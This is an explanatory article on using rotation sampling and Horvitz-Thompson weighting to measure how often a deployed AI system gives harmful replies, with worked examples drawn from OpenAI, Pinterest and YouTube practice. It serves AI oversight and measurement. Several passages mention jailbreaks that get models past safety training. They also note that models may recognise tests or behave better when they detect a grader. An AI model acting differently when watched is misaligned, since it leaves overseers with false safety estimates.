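# Rotation sampling and Horvitz-Thompson weighting for tracking harmful outputs of deployed AI systems

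## The rate to be measured and the vocabulary of sampling

Survey statisticians use rotation sampling and Horvitz-Thompson weighting to follow a large population through repeated small samples. In a rotation panel, some sampled units stay from one period to the next while new ones replace the rest, so the statistician can compare the same units over time. Horvitz-Thompson weights correct for some units having a better chance of selection than others. Statistical agencies have run rotating labour-force surveys for decades, and some online platforms use weighted samples to measure how much rule-breaking content their users see. Using the two techniques together on the replies of a deployed AI system is still a proposal.

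A chat service with hundreds of millions of users sends out far more replies than anyone can read. A cheap classifier can run over all of them, but deciding whether a particular reply is harmful takes closer review by a trained person or by a capable language model working from a detailed policy, and each review costs money. So the company grades perhaps a few thousand replies a week to estimate how often the system gives harmful replies and whether that rate is changing. Outsiders also have reason to want this information. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord under which an "independent external auditor" is to assess whether each company's internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The six have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan,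 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### A log of six replies

Suppose a very small service sent six replies last week. A reply here means one assistant turn in a conversation.

| Reply | Account | Conversation | Times read | Harmful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A-1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | A | A-1 | 95 | no |
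| 3 | A | A-1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | B | B-1 | 1 | no |
| 5 | B | B-2 | 1 | no |
| 6 | C | C-1 | 1 | yes |

The *population* is everything the claim is about, here all six replies. The *harmful-output rate* is the share of replies in a stated population and period that meet a written definition of harm. In this example it is 2 in 6, or 33,333 per 100,000, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic short.

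Samplers draw from a *frame*, the list or log that gives access to a population's members, and the frame may leave some of them out. Statistics Canada warns in its guidance on frames that when practical limits exclude part of the target population, valid inferences apply only to the rest. AI companies already face this limit. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow the company to use their data to improve models. If account C in the small log had opted out, the frame would hold only replies 1 to 5, one of them harmful. Grading all five would give the frame's rate of 20%, but it would not show the rate for the whole log.

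Now suppose the frame is complete but the grader has time for only two replies. She writes the six numbers on slips of paper and draws two, which are her *sample*. Each reply had an *inclusion probability* of 2/6, the chance, fixed by the sampling design, that it would enter the sample. The fifteen possible pairs are equally likely. Six contain no harmful reply and give an estimated rate of 0%, eight contain one and give 50%, and one contains both and gives 100%. The average estimate over all fifteen pairs is (6 × 0 + 8 × 50 + 1 × 100) / 15 = 33.3%, which is the true rate.

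*Bias* is the gap between that average and the truth. Here it is zero, so the procedure is unbiased, even though none of the fifteen samples gives the right answer. With account C missing from the frame, the average would be 20% and the bias about minus 13 percentage points. *Variance* measures the scatter of the estimates as their mean squared distance from their own average, here 0.089. Its square root, the *standard error*, is about 0.30, or 30 percentage points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful, as one would expect from two replies. When the sample is a small fraction of the population, grading four times as many replies cuts the standard error roughly in half, but it does not reduce bias from a bad frame.

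### Only the draw is random

The calculation above needed no theory of why replies 3 and 6 were harmful. This is the central idea of *design-based inference*, which Lohr (2009) sets out compactly in *The Care, Feeding, and Training of Survey Statisticians*. Let yᵢ be 1 if reply i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let Zᵢ be 1 if reply i enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The y values are fixed numbers, already in the log whether or not anybody reads them. Only the Z values are random, and the sampler sets their probabilities.

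For a simple random sample of n replies out of N, the sample share, (1/n) Σ Zᵢyᵢ, is an unbiased estimate of the true rate. Every Zᵢ has expected value n/N, so the expected value of the estimate is (1/n) Σ (n/N)yᵢ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ, which is the true rate. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) presents this as the classical theorem of the approach and gives a general method, which is to describe the finite population and the design, then work out how the estimate behaves over the draws the design allows. An estimator is *design-unbiased* if its average over those draws, with the population held fixed, equals the true value. When inclusion probabilities differ between replies, the sample share is no longer design-unbiased. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator gives a design-unbiased estimate of the total by dividing each sampled value by its inclusion probability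 and summing the results.

The alternative is to treat the y values themselves as random, model the process that produces them, and use the model to predict the replies that nobody graded. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, call the randomness in such models "largely allegorical", since it comes from assumptions such as an imaginary infinite population from which the real one was drawn. For AI traffic, the model would have to cover, among other things, who tries to misuse the service, how attempts cluster in time, and how the system behaves in each language, and a new release of the AI system could suddenly invalidate it. The design-based approach needs no such model. If a coordinated group sends ten thousand malicious requests on Tuesday afternoon, the estimate for the week remains unbiased, because the replies to those requests had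 the same known chance of selection as all the others.

According to *Discussion of "Calibrated Bayes"* (2011), Hansen, Madow and Tepping (1983) preferred design-based inference for descriptive questions in reasonably large, well-designed surveys because it avoids the errors of a wrong model and gives up little precision. The questions here are descriptive, but the argument covers only the error from examining some replies instead of all of them. Lohr points out that a probability design cannot handle measurement error or nonresponse, which do require a model. When a grader misreads replies, that is measurement error.

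### One log, several rates

"The rate of harmful output" could mean at least four things, and each has a different value in the log of six replies. The rate is 2 in 6, or 33%, per reply. It is 2 in 4 per conversation, since conversations A-1 and C-1 each contain a harmful reply, and 2 in 3 per active account.

The remaining version weights each reply by how often people read it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure of this kind used at the image-sharing site Pinterest. It defines prevalence as views of violating items divided by all views, so an item that nobody saw does not count. In the log, account A shared reply 2, which received 95 of the 100 reads. The two harmful replies were read once each, so the exposure-weighted rate is 2%. Most replies in a private chat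 have exactly one reader, so the exposure-weighted and per-reply rates are nearly equal there. The rates differ when users publish conversations or when a bot posts in a public channel.

Which of these rates is right depends on the question. An engineer comparing two versions of a model probably wants the per-reply rate. Someone asking how many people received a harmful reply wants the per-account rate, though one person can hold several accounts. If a harm builds up over many turns, such as a model slowly going along with a delusion, it may only make sense to count it per conversation.

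The choice matters even more for trends, because the rates can move in opposite directions. Take a service with a thousand active accounts over two weeks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replies | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Harmful replies | 60 | 45 |
| Accounts with at least one harmful reply | 10 | 30 |
| Harmful replies per 100,000 replies | 60 | 30 |
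| Affected accounts per 100,000 accounts | 1,000 | 3,000 |

In the first week, ten people found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, and each used it to extract six harmful replies. The company then blocked the jailbreak and released an update that occasionally gave dangerous medical advice to people asking ordinary questions. The share of replies that were harmful halved, but the share of accounts that received a harmful reply tripled. Both figures are accurate, so a company that had not committed to one in advance could choose which to report.

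Heavier use can produce the same split without any change in who is affected. If each reply independently has a chance p of being harmful, an account that receives k replies has a chance 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of at least one harmful reply. With p at 60 per 100,000 and k at 100, that chance is 5.8%. If p falls by a third, to 40 per 100,000, while k doubles to 200, the chance rises to 7.7%. Harmful replies cluster in practice, so assuming independence overstates both percentages, but heavier use still pushes the per-account rate up. A per-account rate also can't be interpreted without its period, because each account has more chances of receiving a harmful reply in a month than in a week.

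Published rates depend heavily on the denominator. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) gives a base of more than 800 million weekly users, so the small user percentage amounts to over a million people a week.

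The per-user figure is three times the per-message figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because only the message figure includes implicit signs and ideation. OpenAI's other categories allow a cleaner comparison. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same description applies to both figures, 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, a factor of five. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figures are 0.07% and 0.01%, nominally a factor of seven, though because of rounding the actual ratio could be anywhere between about four and fifteen.

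All of these figures describe what users wrote, so they don't measure the rate of harmful replies. A service could answer every one of those messages well. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction, in live traffic, in replies that fall short of its desired behaviour on suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the starting rate.

### Why user reports and hard test prompts do not give a rate

Companies already hold two large collections of bad replies, those that users report and those that difficult test prompts elicit. Neither has known inclusion probabilities for ordinary traffic.

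With reports, users decide what enters the sample. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms, that some users do not report content they were looking for, and that rare categories yield too few reports to monitor. At Pinterest, measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Failure to report sought-out content is likely to be a bigger problem for a chat system, where a person who asked for dangerous help and got it has good reason not to report it. The number of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. If a redesign makes the report button easier to find, and the share of harmful replies that users report rises from 1% to 2%, reports double even though the system's behavior has not changed.

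A record of accurate results does not replace a sampling design. Lohr recalls the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine whose editors vouched for their 1936 election poll because it had called every election correctly for twenty years. The poll gave Landon 55% of the vote, but Roosevelt won with 61%. Lohr similarly criticizes modern polls of volunteers that report a margin of error, because the margin has no basis without either a probability sample or a careful model.

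Difficult test prompts are flawed in a different way, because people choose prompts that are likely to produce failures. In 2025, OpenAI's automated grading scored its new model as 91% compliant with the desired behaviour on more than a thousand challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. The other 9% does not estimate how often the model fails in use, and OpenAI says such error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

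OpenAI's 2026 study gives some evidence that hard tests are poor at tracking changes in the real rate, as well as its level. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more when a new model came out, the challenging prompts predicted both the direction of the change and the eventual rate less well than replay, in which the new model is given the earlier part of real conversations and generates new replies. This may be partly because models recognise tests. GPT-5.2 classified almost all items from conventional, mostly synthetic test sets as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. Hard prompts are still necessary for very rare failures, since a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a random sample of a million.

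### Two conditions on unbiasedness

A random sample of logged replies avoids these problems, but its guarantee depends on two conditions, which the six-reply log met without anyone having to check.

One assumption is that the population does not change. Last week's replies are a fixed set, so a sample can estimate the rate of harmful ones without bias. A trend compares last week with this week, and between the two, some users have left, others have arrived, people have found new uses for the system, and the company may have replaced the model. Each weekly estimate can be unbiased for its own week, while the difference between them combines changes in the system with changes in what people ask of it. Can an estimate still be unbiased when the population changes, and if so, for which quantity?

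The other condition is that sampling the replies does not change them. Aronow and colleagues argue that this is a strong assumption and that surveys usually take it for granted. Their example is a researcher who surveys three of ten historical rebel groups in Colombia, in random order, about their membership. To treat each group as having a single answer, the researcher has to assume that the answer does not depend on which other groups are surveyed or in what order. The corresponding assumption for an AI service fails if a model behaves better when it detects a grader, or if the company suspends an account after grading a reply sent to it, which changes the following week's log. Is the estimate still unbiased when the sampling and the replies depend on each other?

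## How Horvitz-Thompson weights correct for unequal selection

If one reply in a thousand is harmful, a simple random sample of 10,000 replies will include about ten harmful ones, and almost all the graded replies will be harmless. A company with a classifier that takes little compute would rather grade more of the replies that the classifier flags, but then the share of harmful replies in the sample will be far higher than the share among all replies. Horvitz-Thompson weights correct for this difference when the company estimates the overall share.

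As before, yᵢ is 1 if reply i is harmful and Zᵢ is 1 if it enters the sample. Let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. The estimated number of harmful replies is

Ŷ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the sample.

The factor 1/πᵢ is the reply's *weight*. Strief and Meeden's *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* gives the usual interpretation that a unit's weight is the number of population units it represents. A reply with a 1 in 198 chance of selection represents itself and 197 ungraded replies.

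The proof that Ŷ is design-unbiased takes three lines. Since Zᵢ is 0 for every reply outside the sample, Ŷ equals Σ Zᵢyᵢ/πᵢ summed over all N replies in the population. Only the Zᵢ are random, and the expected value of Zᵢ is πᵢ. So

E(Ŷ) = Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = Σ yᵢ,

which is the true number of harmful replies, and dividing by N gives the rate. The draws don't have to be independent of each other for this to hold, and the classifier doesn't have to be accurate. The proof does assume that yᵢ is the same whether or not anyone samples the reply.

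The weights 1/πᵢ are the only fixed weights that make the estimated total unbiased for every possible pattern of harm. If reply i is counted αᵢ times whenever it enters the sample, the expected total is Σ αᵢπᵢyᵢ, which equals the true total Σ yᵢ for every pattern only when αᵢ = 1/πᵢ. Einbeck, Augustin and Singer credit this uniqueness result to Horvitz and Thompson in *Smoothing, sampling, Basu’s elephants*.

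Dividing by πᵢ requires πᵢ to be above zero. If a company grades only flagged replies, all the others have a selection probability of zero. Harmful replies among them can never enter the estimate, and reweighting the flagged ones cannot account for them. *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* notes that such a design rules out unbiased estimation of totals. Replies missing from the sampling frame also have a selection probability of zero.

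The sampler must also know every πᵢ, and each must be the probability actually used in the draw. *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2021), a worked example in the programming language R, contains an error that shows why. In two of its four simulations, the code draws Belgian municipalities with probabilities based on their population, then weights them with probabilities based on their position in the list. In one of these, the true total is 60,436, but the Horvitz-Thompson estimates average about 16.3 million over ten runs. A company makes the same mistake on a smaller scale if it changes its sampling rate on Wednesday but weights the whole week by Monday's rate.

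### Drawing with and without replacement

Horvitz and Thompson (1952) presented their estimator in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* as a general technique for sampling without replacement, where no unit can appear twice. Narain had published it a year earlier, which is why *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2014) includes his name. *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities* (2009) traces the idea of unequal-probability sampling to Hansen and Hurwitz, who worked it out in 1943 for sampling with replacement.

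In their scheme each of m draws picks unit i with probability pᵢ, and the pᵢ add up to 1. The *Hansen-Hurwitz estimator* divides the value found at each draw by its pᵢ and averages over the draws:

(1/m) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ, summed over the m draws.

A single draw gives an unbiased estimate of the total, because Σ pᵢ(yᵢ/pᵢ) = Σ yᵢ. The draws are independent, so the variance of the average is the variance of one draw divided by m, and the sampler can estimate it from the spread of the m values of yᵢ/pᵢ. This simplicity is the method's main advantage, but drawing the same unit again adds no new information.

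Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* explains that the Horvitz-Thompson estimator works for sampling with or without replacement, provided πᵢ is the probability that unit i appears in the sample at least once. The choice makes little difference in a very large log. Dobi and colleagues, who measure prevalence at Pinterest using the Hansen-Hurwitz formula in ratio form, found similar estimates with both methods and typically slightly lower variance without replacement.

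### A million replies and a classifier

Suppose a service sent 1,000,000 replies last week and 1,000 of them were harmful. A classifier flagged 10,000 replies, including 600 of the harmful ones, and missed the other 400. The company grades 5,000 flagged replies and 5,000 unflagged replies, each chosen at random.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
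| Harmful replies | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Graded | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 1/2 | 1/198 | |
| Weight | 2 | 198 | |
| Harmful replies in the sample, on average | 300 | 2.02 | 302.02 |
| The same, weighted | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The raw sample rate is about 3%, thirty times the true rate of 0.1%. The weighted total is right on average.

The estimate still varies from week to week. The flagged group contributes close to 600 every time. The rest depends on how many of the 400 missed replies are among the 5,000 unflagged replies the company grades, and each one adds 198 to the estimate. With none, the estimate is about 600; with two, it is about 996; and with four, it is about 1,392.

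The variance formula puts a number on this. Ŷ is a sum of the Zᵢ multiplied by constants, so its variance needs only the variance of each Zᵢ, which is πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and the covariance of each pair, which is πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ. Here πᵢⱼ is the *joint inclusion probability*, the chance that replies i and j are both in the sample. Putting these together,

V(Ŷ) = Σ (1 − πᵢ)yᵢ²/πᵢ + ΣΣ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ)(yᵢ/πᵢ)(yⱼ/πⱼ),

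with the double sum running over all pairs of different replies, in both orders.

Since yᵢ is 0 or 1, harmless replies add nothing to the first sum, and each harmful reply adds its weight minus one. In the example, the sum is 600 × 1 + 400 × 197 = 79,400. A simple random sample of 10,000 gives every reply a weight of 100, so its sum is 1,000 × 99 = 99,000. The covariance terms reduce both figures by about 0.1%. The standard error is therefore about 282 harmful replies with unequal selection and 314 with simple random sampling, or 28 and 31 per 100,000 replies, where the true rate is 100 per 100,000.

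That gain is disappointing for a classifier that catches 60% of the harm while flagging 1% of the traffic. Over 99% of the variance comes from the 400 harmful replies it missed, because each one counts 198 times when it is sampled. The company used half its budget to measure the flagged group very precisely, but almost all the uncertainty is in the unflagged group.

### Dividing the budget better

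The best split of a fixed number of grades between groups is *Neyman allocation*, named after Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sampling from finite populations* credits with setting out the merits of probability sampling over purposive selection. Each group gets grades in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no value with rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the calculation is short:

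| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful rate | 6% | 0.0404% |
| Standard deviation | 0.2375 | 0.0201 |
| Size × standard deviation | 2,375 | 19,896 |
| Share of the 10,000 grades | about 1,070 | about 8,930 |
| Weight | 9.3 | 111 |

The standard error falls to about 220. A simple random sample would need about 20,100 grades to match that, compared with only about 12,400 to match the equal split. So the classifier can double the effective sample size, but only if most of the grades go to replies it did not flag, which is probably the opposite of what most people would do first.

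The company doesn't know the two standard deviations in advance and would have to estimate them from earlier periods. An imperfect split is tolerable because the standard error rises fairly slowly away from the optimum. With 2,000 grades in the flagged group, nearly twice the ideal, it is still only about 227.

A worse problem is that the company has to estimate the standard error from the same few harmful replies. Under the equal split, the sample has about a 13% chance of including none of the 400 missed replies. The estimate is then about 600, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 24 because the unflagged group appears to contain no harmful replies. The company would report roughly 600 plus or minus 50 when the true number is 1,000. Neyman allocation reduces the chance of this to about 3%. A weekly report should give the number of harmful replies found in each group alongside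 the margin of error, since a margin based on two or three harmful replies from a group with a weight of 198 is unreliable.

### Estimating the variance from one sample

The variance formula includes replies that nobody graded, so the sampler has to estimate the variance, again by Horvitz-Thompson weighting. The estimator keeps the terms for sampled replies and pairs and divides each by its probability of being in the sample, πᵢ for a single reply and πᵢⱼ for a pair. The estimate is unbiased if every joint probability is known and above zero, but it can be negative, which a true variance cannot be.

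In 1953 Yates and Grundy published a different form for designs with a fixed sample size:

V(Ŷ) = ½ ΣΣ (πᵢπⱼ − πᵢⱼ)(yᵢ/πᵢ − yⱼ/πⱼ)².

When the sample size is fixed, the Yates-Grundy form equals the first formula exactly and is usually the better choice. Its sample version, with each term divided by πᵢⱼ, cannot be negative as long as πᵢⱼ never exceeds πᵢπⱼ, which is true of many standard designs. When the sample size is random, the Yates-Grundy form leaves out the variation due to the size, so the sampler has to use the first formula.

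The Yates-Grundy form also shows which inclusion probabilities are good. If yᵢ/πᵢ is the same for all units, every squared difference is zero and so is the variance. According to Einbeck and colleagues, Horvitz and Thompson already knew that probabilities proportional to the values would be optimal. Nobody can set them exactly this way, since that would require knowing the values in advance, and for harmful replies it would mean giving harmless ones a probability of zero. But the result explains why a good guess at yᵢ helps, and a continuous risk score is a finer guess than a flag.

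Joint probabilities are often hard to compute in practice. Strief and Meeden note that computing them can be impossible, in which case statisticians use approximations. A company sampling its own logs can avoid this problem by using a separate random number to decide whether to include each reply. Then πᵢⱼ equals πᵢπⱼ, the covariances are zero, and the variance is just the first sum. The drawback is that the sample size varies from week to week.

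### Dividing by the estimated population size

When the sample size varies, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of a count can exceed the population size. Suppose a company selects each of its 1,000,000 replies independently with probability 1/100 and happens to get 10,200 of them, of which 10,190 are harmless. Each sampled reply has a weight of 100, so the estimated number of harmless replies is 1,019,000, which is 19,000 more than the total number of replies.

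The *Hájek estimator* of a rate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the known N:

(Σ yᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ 1/πᵢ), with both sums over the sample.

In this case it gives 10,190/10,200, or 99.9%. The denominator is an unbiased estimate of N, so when a sample is too large by chance, the numerator and denominator are both too large. The ratio of the two unbiased estimates is biased, but only slightly in large samples.

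Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, list three situations from a standard textbook by Särndal and co-authors in which the Hájek estimator has the lower variance even though N is known: the values are all close to their mean, the sample size varies, or large values go with small inclusion probabilities. When N is unknown, only the Hájek form is available. N will often be unknown for a subgroup that a company can identify only by grading, such as replies that give medical advice.

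The Hájek estimator's advantage mostly disappears when harm is rare. Its approximate variance replaces the yᵢ in the Horvitz-Thompson variance with yᵢ minus the overall rate, and subtracting 0.001 changes very little. Datta and Polson's simulations also showed a smaller advantage for less likely outcomes. The mean squared error of Horvitz-Thompson was 4.3 times that of Hájek when the outcome had a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, but 1.6 times when the probability was between 0.1 and 0.4. In the million-reply example the two estimators agree exactly, because 5,000 weights of 2 and 5,000 weights of 198 always add up to 1,000,000. If the company selected each reply independently at the same rates, the standard error would be about 282 for both.

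Li's Bayesian estimator did better than either in those simulations. It is almost the raw share of positives in the sample and ignores the πᵢ, which works well when selection is unrelated to the outcome. Datta and Polson show that it becomes biased when selection and outcome are correlated. Selecting on a classifier's flag creates that correlation, and Li's formula would give about 3% for the sample in the table.

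### Basu's elephants

The best-known objection to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is a humorous example from Basu (1971). A circus owner needs the total weight of 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. Three years ago, an elephant called Sambo had the average weight of the herd, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that a sample chosen on purpose can't give an unbiased estimate. They compromise by choosing the elephant at random, with a 99/100 chance of selecting Sambo and a 1/4900 chance for each of the other 49.

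The lottery selects Sambo, and the owner prepares to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. The statistician insists on the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, which is Sambo's weight times 100/99. The statistician then admits that if the lottery had selected Jumbo, the biggest elephant in the herd, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight, and loses the job.

If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, Jumbo 6 and the herd 200, the estimate is 4.04 tonnes when the lottery picks Sambo and 29,400 tonnes when it picks Jumbo. Averaged over the lottery, the estimate is exactly 200 tonnes. But as Alan Welsh points out in *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011), it is far from the true total in every sample the lottery can produce.

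Basu meant this as an attack on judging estimates by their average over samples that were never taken. In the essay, reprinted in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011), he complains that the theorist cannot say how good a particular estimate is and instead answers a question about the estimator's average performance. That average is no use to the owner, who will weigh only one elephant.

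The usual defence of the estimator is that the lottery was a terrible design, because its probabilities had nothing to do with the elephants' weights. Lehtonen and Veijanen (2009) describe the estimator as nearly optimal when the values are roughly proportional to the inclusion probabilities, and very inefficient when they are far from proportional. Unbiasedness is a minimum requirement, and checking the variance formula would have ruled out this plan before any elephant was weighed.

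Hájek's reply, as Datta and Polson recount it, was to use the old records in the estimate too. Let Aᵢ be elephant i's weight three years ago. Hájek's estimator is

(total of all Aᵢ) × (Σ yᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ Aᵢ/πᵢ), with the last two sums over the sample.

With one elephant in the sample, πᵢ cancels. Suppose that three years ago the herd weighed 190 tonnes, Sambo 3.8 and Jumbo 5.7. Sampling Sambo gives an estimate of 190 × 4/3.8 = 200 tonnes, and sampling Jumbo gives 190 × 6/5.7 = 200 tonnes. The estimate is exact here because all the elephants grew by the same proportion, but it would be sensible whenever the old weights are a decent guide to the current ones. If every Aᵢ is set to 1, the formula becomes the ordinary Hájek estimator, scaled up to a total.

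A company could easily recreate the circus lottery when sampling its own logs. Suppose it uses 9,900 of its 10,000 grades on flagged replies, where the harm seems to be, and the other 100 on unflagged replies. Each unflagged reply it grades then has a weight of 9,900. In about 96% of weeks, the sample includes none of the 400 harmful replies that were not flagged, and the estimate is about 600. In nearly all the other weeks, it includes one, and the estimate is about 10,500. The estimates still average 1,000, but their standard error is nearly 2,000.

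Hájek's repair doesn't help much here. Its ordinary form gives the same estimate, because the weights again sum to a million. Using the classifier's score as Aᵢ doesn't help either, because the error comes from harmful replies that the classifier scored as safe. An elephant's old weight is a reasonable guide to its current one, but the classifier's score is wrong for every harmful reply it misses. The problem has to be fixed in the sampling design, by grading enough unflagged replies to keep their weight moderate.

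Another option is to limit the weights and accept some bias. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* replaces very small inclusion probabilities with a threshold to reduce the mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias). In the original equal split, cutting the weight of 198 to 99 would lower the average estimate to 800 and the standard error to about 142. The typical total error, the square root of the mean squared error, would fall from 282 to about 245.

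This looks like a bad trade-off for tracking a trend. Suppose a new jailbreak gets past the classifier, and next week the classifier catches only 200 of the 1,000 harmful replies. The average estimate with the reduced weight drops from 800 to 600. The company would see a 25% improvement even though the number of harmful replies hadn't changed and its classifier had got much worse.

### The weights in a study of ChatGPT messages

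AI companies already weight samples of their logs, though not necessarily to measure harm. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million messages by topic and purpose. They sampled conversations uniformly and took one message from each. The table they drew from was itself a sample whose sampling rate had varied over time, so they adjusted the weights to keep a fixed ratio to the total number of messages sent. For their charts of topics over time, they weighted observations to match each day's message volume.

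This adjustment has no effect within a single day, because every message gets the same factor, but it matters when days are pooled. Consumer users sent about 451 million messages a day in late June 2024, and 53% were unrelated to work. A year later they sent about 2,627 million a day, and 73% were unrelated to work. Pooling equal numbers of messages from the two dates would give a non-work share of 63%. Weighting by volume gives 70%, the correct share for the two dates combined.

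The adjustment resembles the Hájek estimator more than the plain Horvitz-Thompson one, since it scales the sample to a known total. It also extends the results to messages that had no chance of selection. The daily totals cover all consumer plans, but the sample leaves out users who opted out of sharing data for training, those who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. Applying the sampled shares to the full total assumes that the excluded messages are similar to the sampled ones. That may be roughly true when measuring work and non-work use, but leaving out banned accounts could matter a great deal when measuring harmful replies.

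Selection is also unequal because the procedure draws one message from each sampled conversation, so a message in a long conversation is less likely to be selected than one in a short conversation. Suppose a day has two conversations, one with a single message that isn't about a personal crisis and one with nine messages that all are. Drawing one message from each gives a crisis share of 50%, but the true share is 90%. The Horvitz-Thompson weights would be the conversation lengths, 1 and 9, and would restore the 90%. Chatterji and colleagues don't describe such a weight in their account of the sampling, and a daily factor can't replace it because it multiplies both messages equally. Without the length weights, each day's figures count long and short conversations equally.

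The size of this effect on their published shares depends on how much long conversations differ from short ones. The risk is more serious for a harmful-output rate per reply. If a model tends to produce harmful replies late in long conversations, sampling one reply per conversation without length weights will understate the rate. The correction only requires the log to record the number of replies in each conversation.

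## Using risk scores to find rare harms, and how many replies must be graded

The flag in the last section's example divided the traffic into only two groups. Most classifiers produce a *risk score*, a low-compute numerical guess at how likely a reply is to be harmful. A company can use this score to give each reply its own inclusion probability. The company then has to decide how steeply that probability should rise with the score and how many replies to grade.

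### How closely selection should follow the score

Online platforms faced this problem before AI companies did. In 2016, David Radburn-Smith and Emanuel Strauss of Facebook gave a talk on measuring spam with weighted samples, which Facebook (2016) summarised on its engineering site. Strauss and Spencer Beecher also wrote Facebook's *ml_sampler*, a free software package that the company archived in 2021. The package draws an item more often when a model gives it a high score, and reduces the item's weight to compensate. In its demonstration, sampling in proportion to the score gave the narrowest error bars when the model was good, but higher variance when the model was poor. Spreading the sample roughly evenly across the range of scores was the better compromise.

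The best rule for a good score has an exact answer, which Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, derived for YouTube's measurement of videos that break its rules. Suppose the score is *calibrated*, meaning that 2% of the replies with a score of 0.02 are harmful. Let gᵢ be the calibrated score of reply i and μ the overall harmful-output rate. With n draws with replacement, the variance of the estimated rate is (A − μ²)/n, where A depends on the rule for drawing:

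| Chance of drawing reply i | A |
| --- | --- |
| Equal for all replies | μ |
| Proportional to √gᵢ | (average of √gᵢ)² |
| Proportional to gᵢ | μ |

The square-root rule is the best possible rule, and under it a reply that is 100 times as likely as another to be harmful should be 10 times as likely to enter the sample. The last row, which follows from the same formula, shows that sampling in proportion to a perfectly calibrated score is no more precise than ignoring the score. In the million-reply example, it would find about 360 harmful replies instead of 10, but the standard error would still be 314. Most of the extra finds are high-scoring replies with small weights, while the few low-scoring harmful replies have very large weights. Finding more harmful replies is useful for studying what went wrong, but it doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of the rate.

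Risk scores are rarely calibrated in practice. Developers usually train classifiers on data with extra positive examples, which distorts the scores. Liu suggests correcting for this by using past graded samples to work out how often items at each score level were bad. That mapping goes out of date when people learn to make content that the classifier misses. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes classifiers that examine only the AI's side of a conversation, also warns against assuming that calibration carries over to deployment traffic. Poor calibration makes estimates less precise but does not bias them.

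### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi and colleagues describe a measurement system at Pinterest that is the closest documented practice to what an AI company would need, though it samples images and videos that people have posted rather than AI replies. It has run daily for over a year in several policy areas. Each day's population is every item that received at least one view, and the system estimates the exposure-weighted rate.

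Every item gets a weight,

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of views, s is its risk score from the company's existing safety models, and ν, γ and ε are settings. The item's chance on a single draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In production ν and γ are both 1, so an item with twice the views or twice the score is about twice as likely to be drawn. Setting γ to 0 removes the influence of the score. Setting it to 2 makes an item with ten times the score about a hundred times as likely to be drawn.

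The floor, ε, is a small positive number that keeps every item selectable, even one with a score close to zero. Items with no score yet get a substitute, such as the day's median. This meets the formal condition for unbiasedness, but a very small floor still allows very large weights. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, ε was one in a million and the average score was about 0.2, so an item with a score near zero could count up to 200,000 times as much as it would in a sample drawn by views alone. Liu describes a stronger safeguard called *defensive importance sampling*, in which a share λ of the draws is made without the score and the rest are made with it. No item can then count more than 1/λ times its ordinary weight, so making a fifth of the draws without the score limits any item to five times its ordinary weight.

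A day's log can contain tens of millions of items, so the system samples it in one pass using *weighted reservoir sampling*. For each item, it generates a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes a key, −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the m items with the smallest keys, where m is the day's labelling budget, and never holds more than m items in memory. A larger weight makes the key smaller, so the item is more likely to be kept. If τ is the largest key kept, an item with weight w had a chance of about 1 − exp(−wτ) of having a key below τ, so storing τ is enough to compute approximate inclusion probabilities later.

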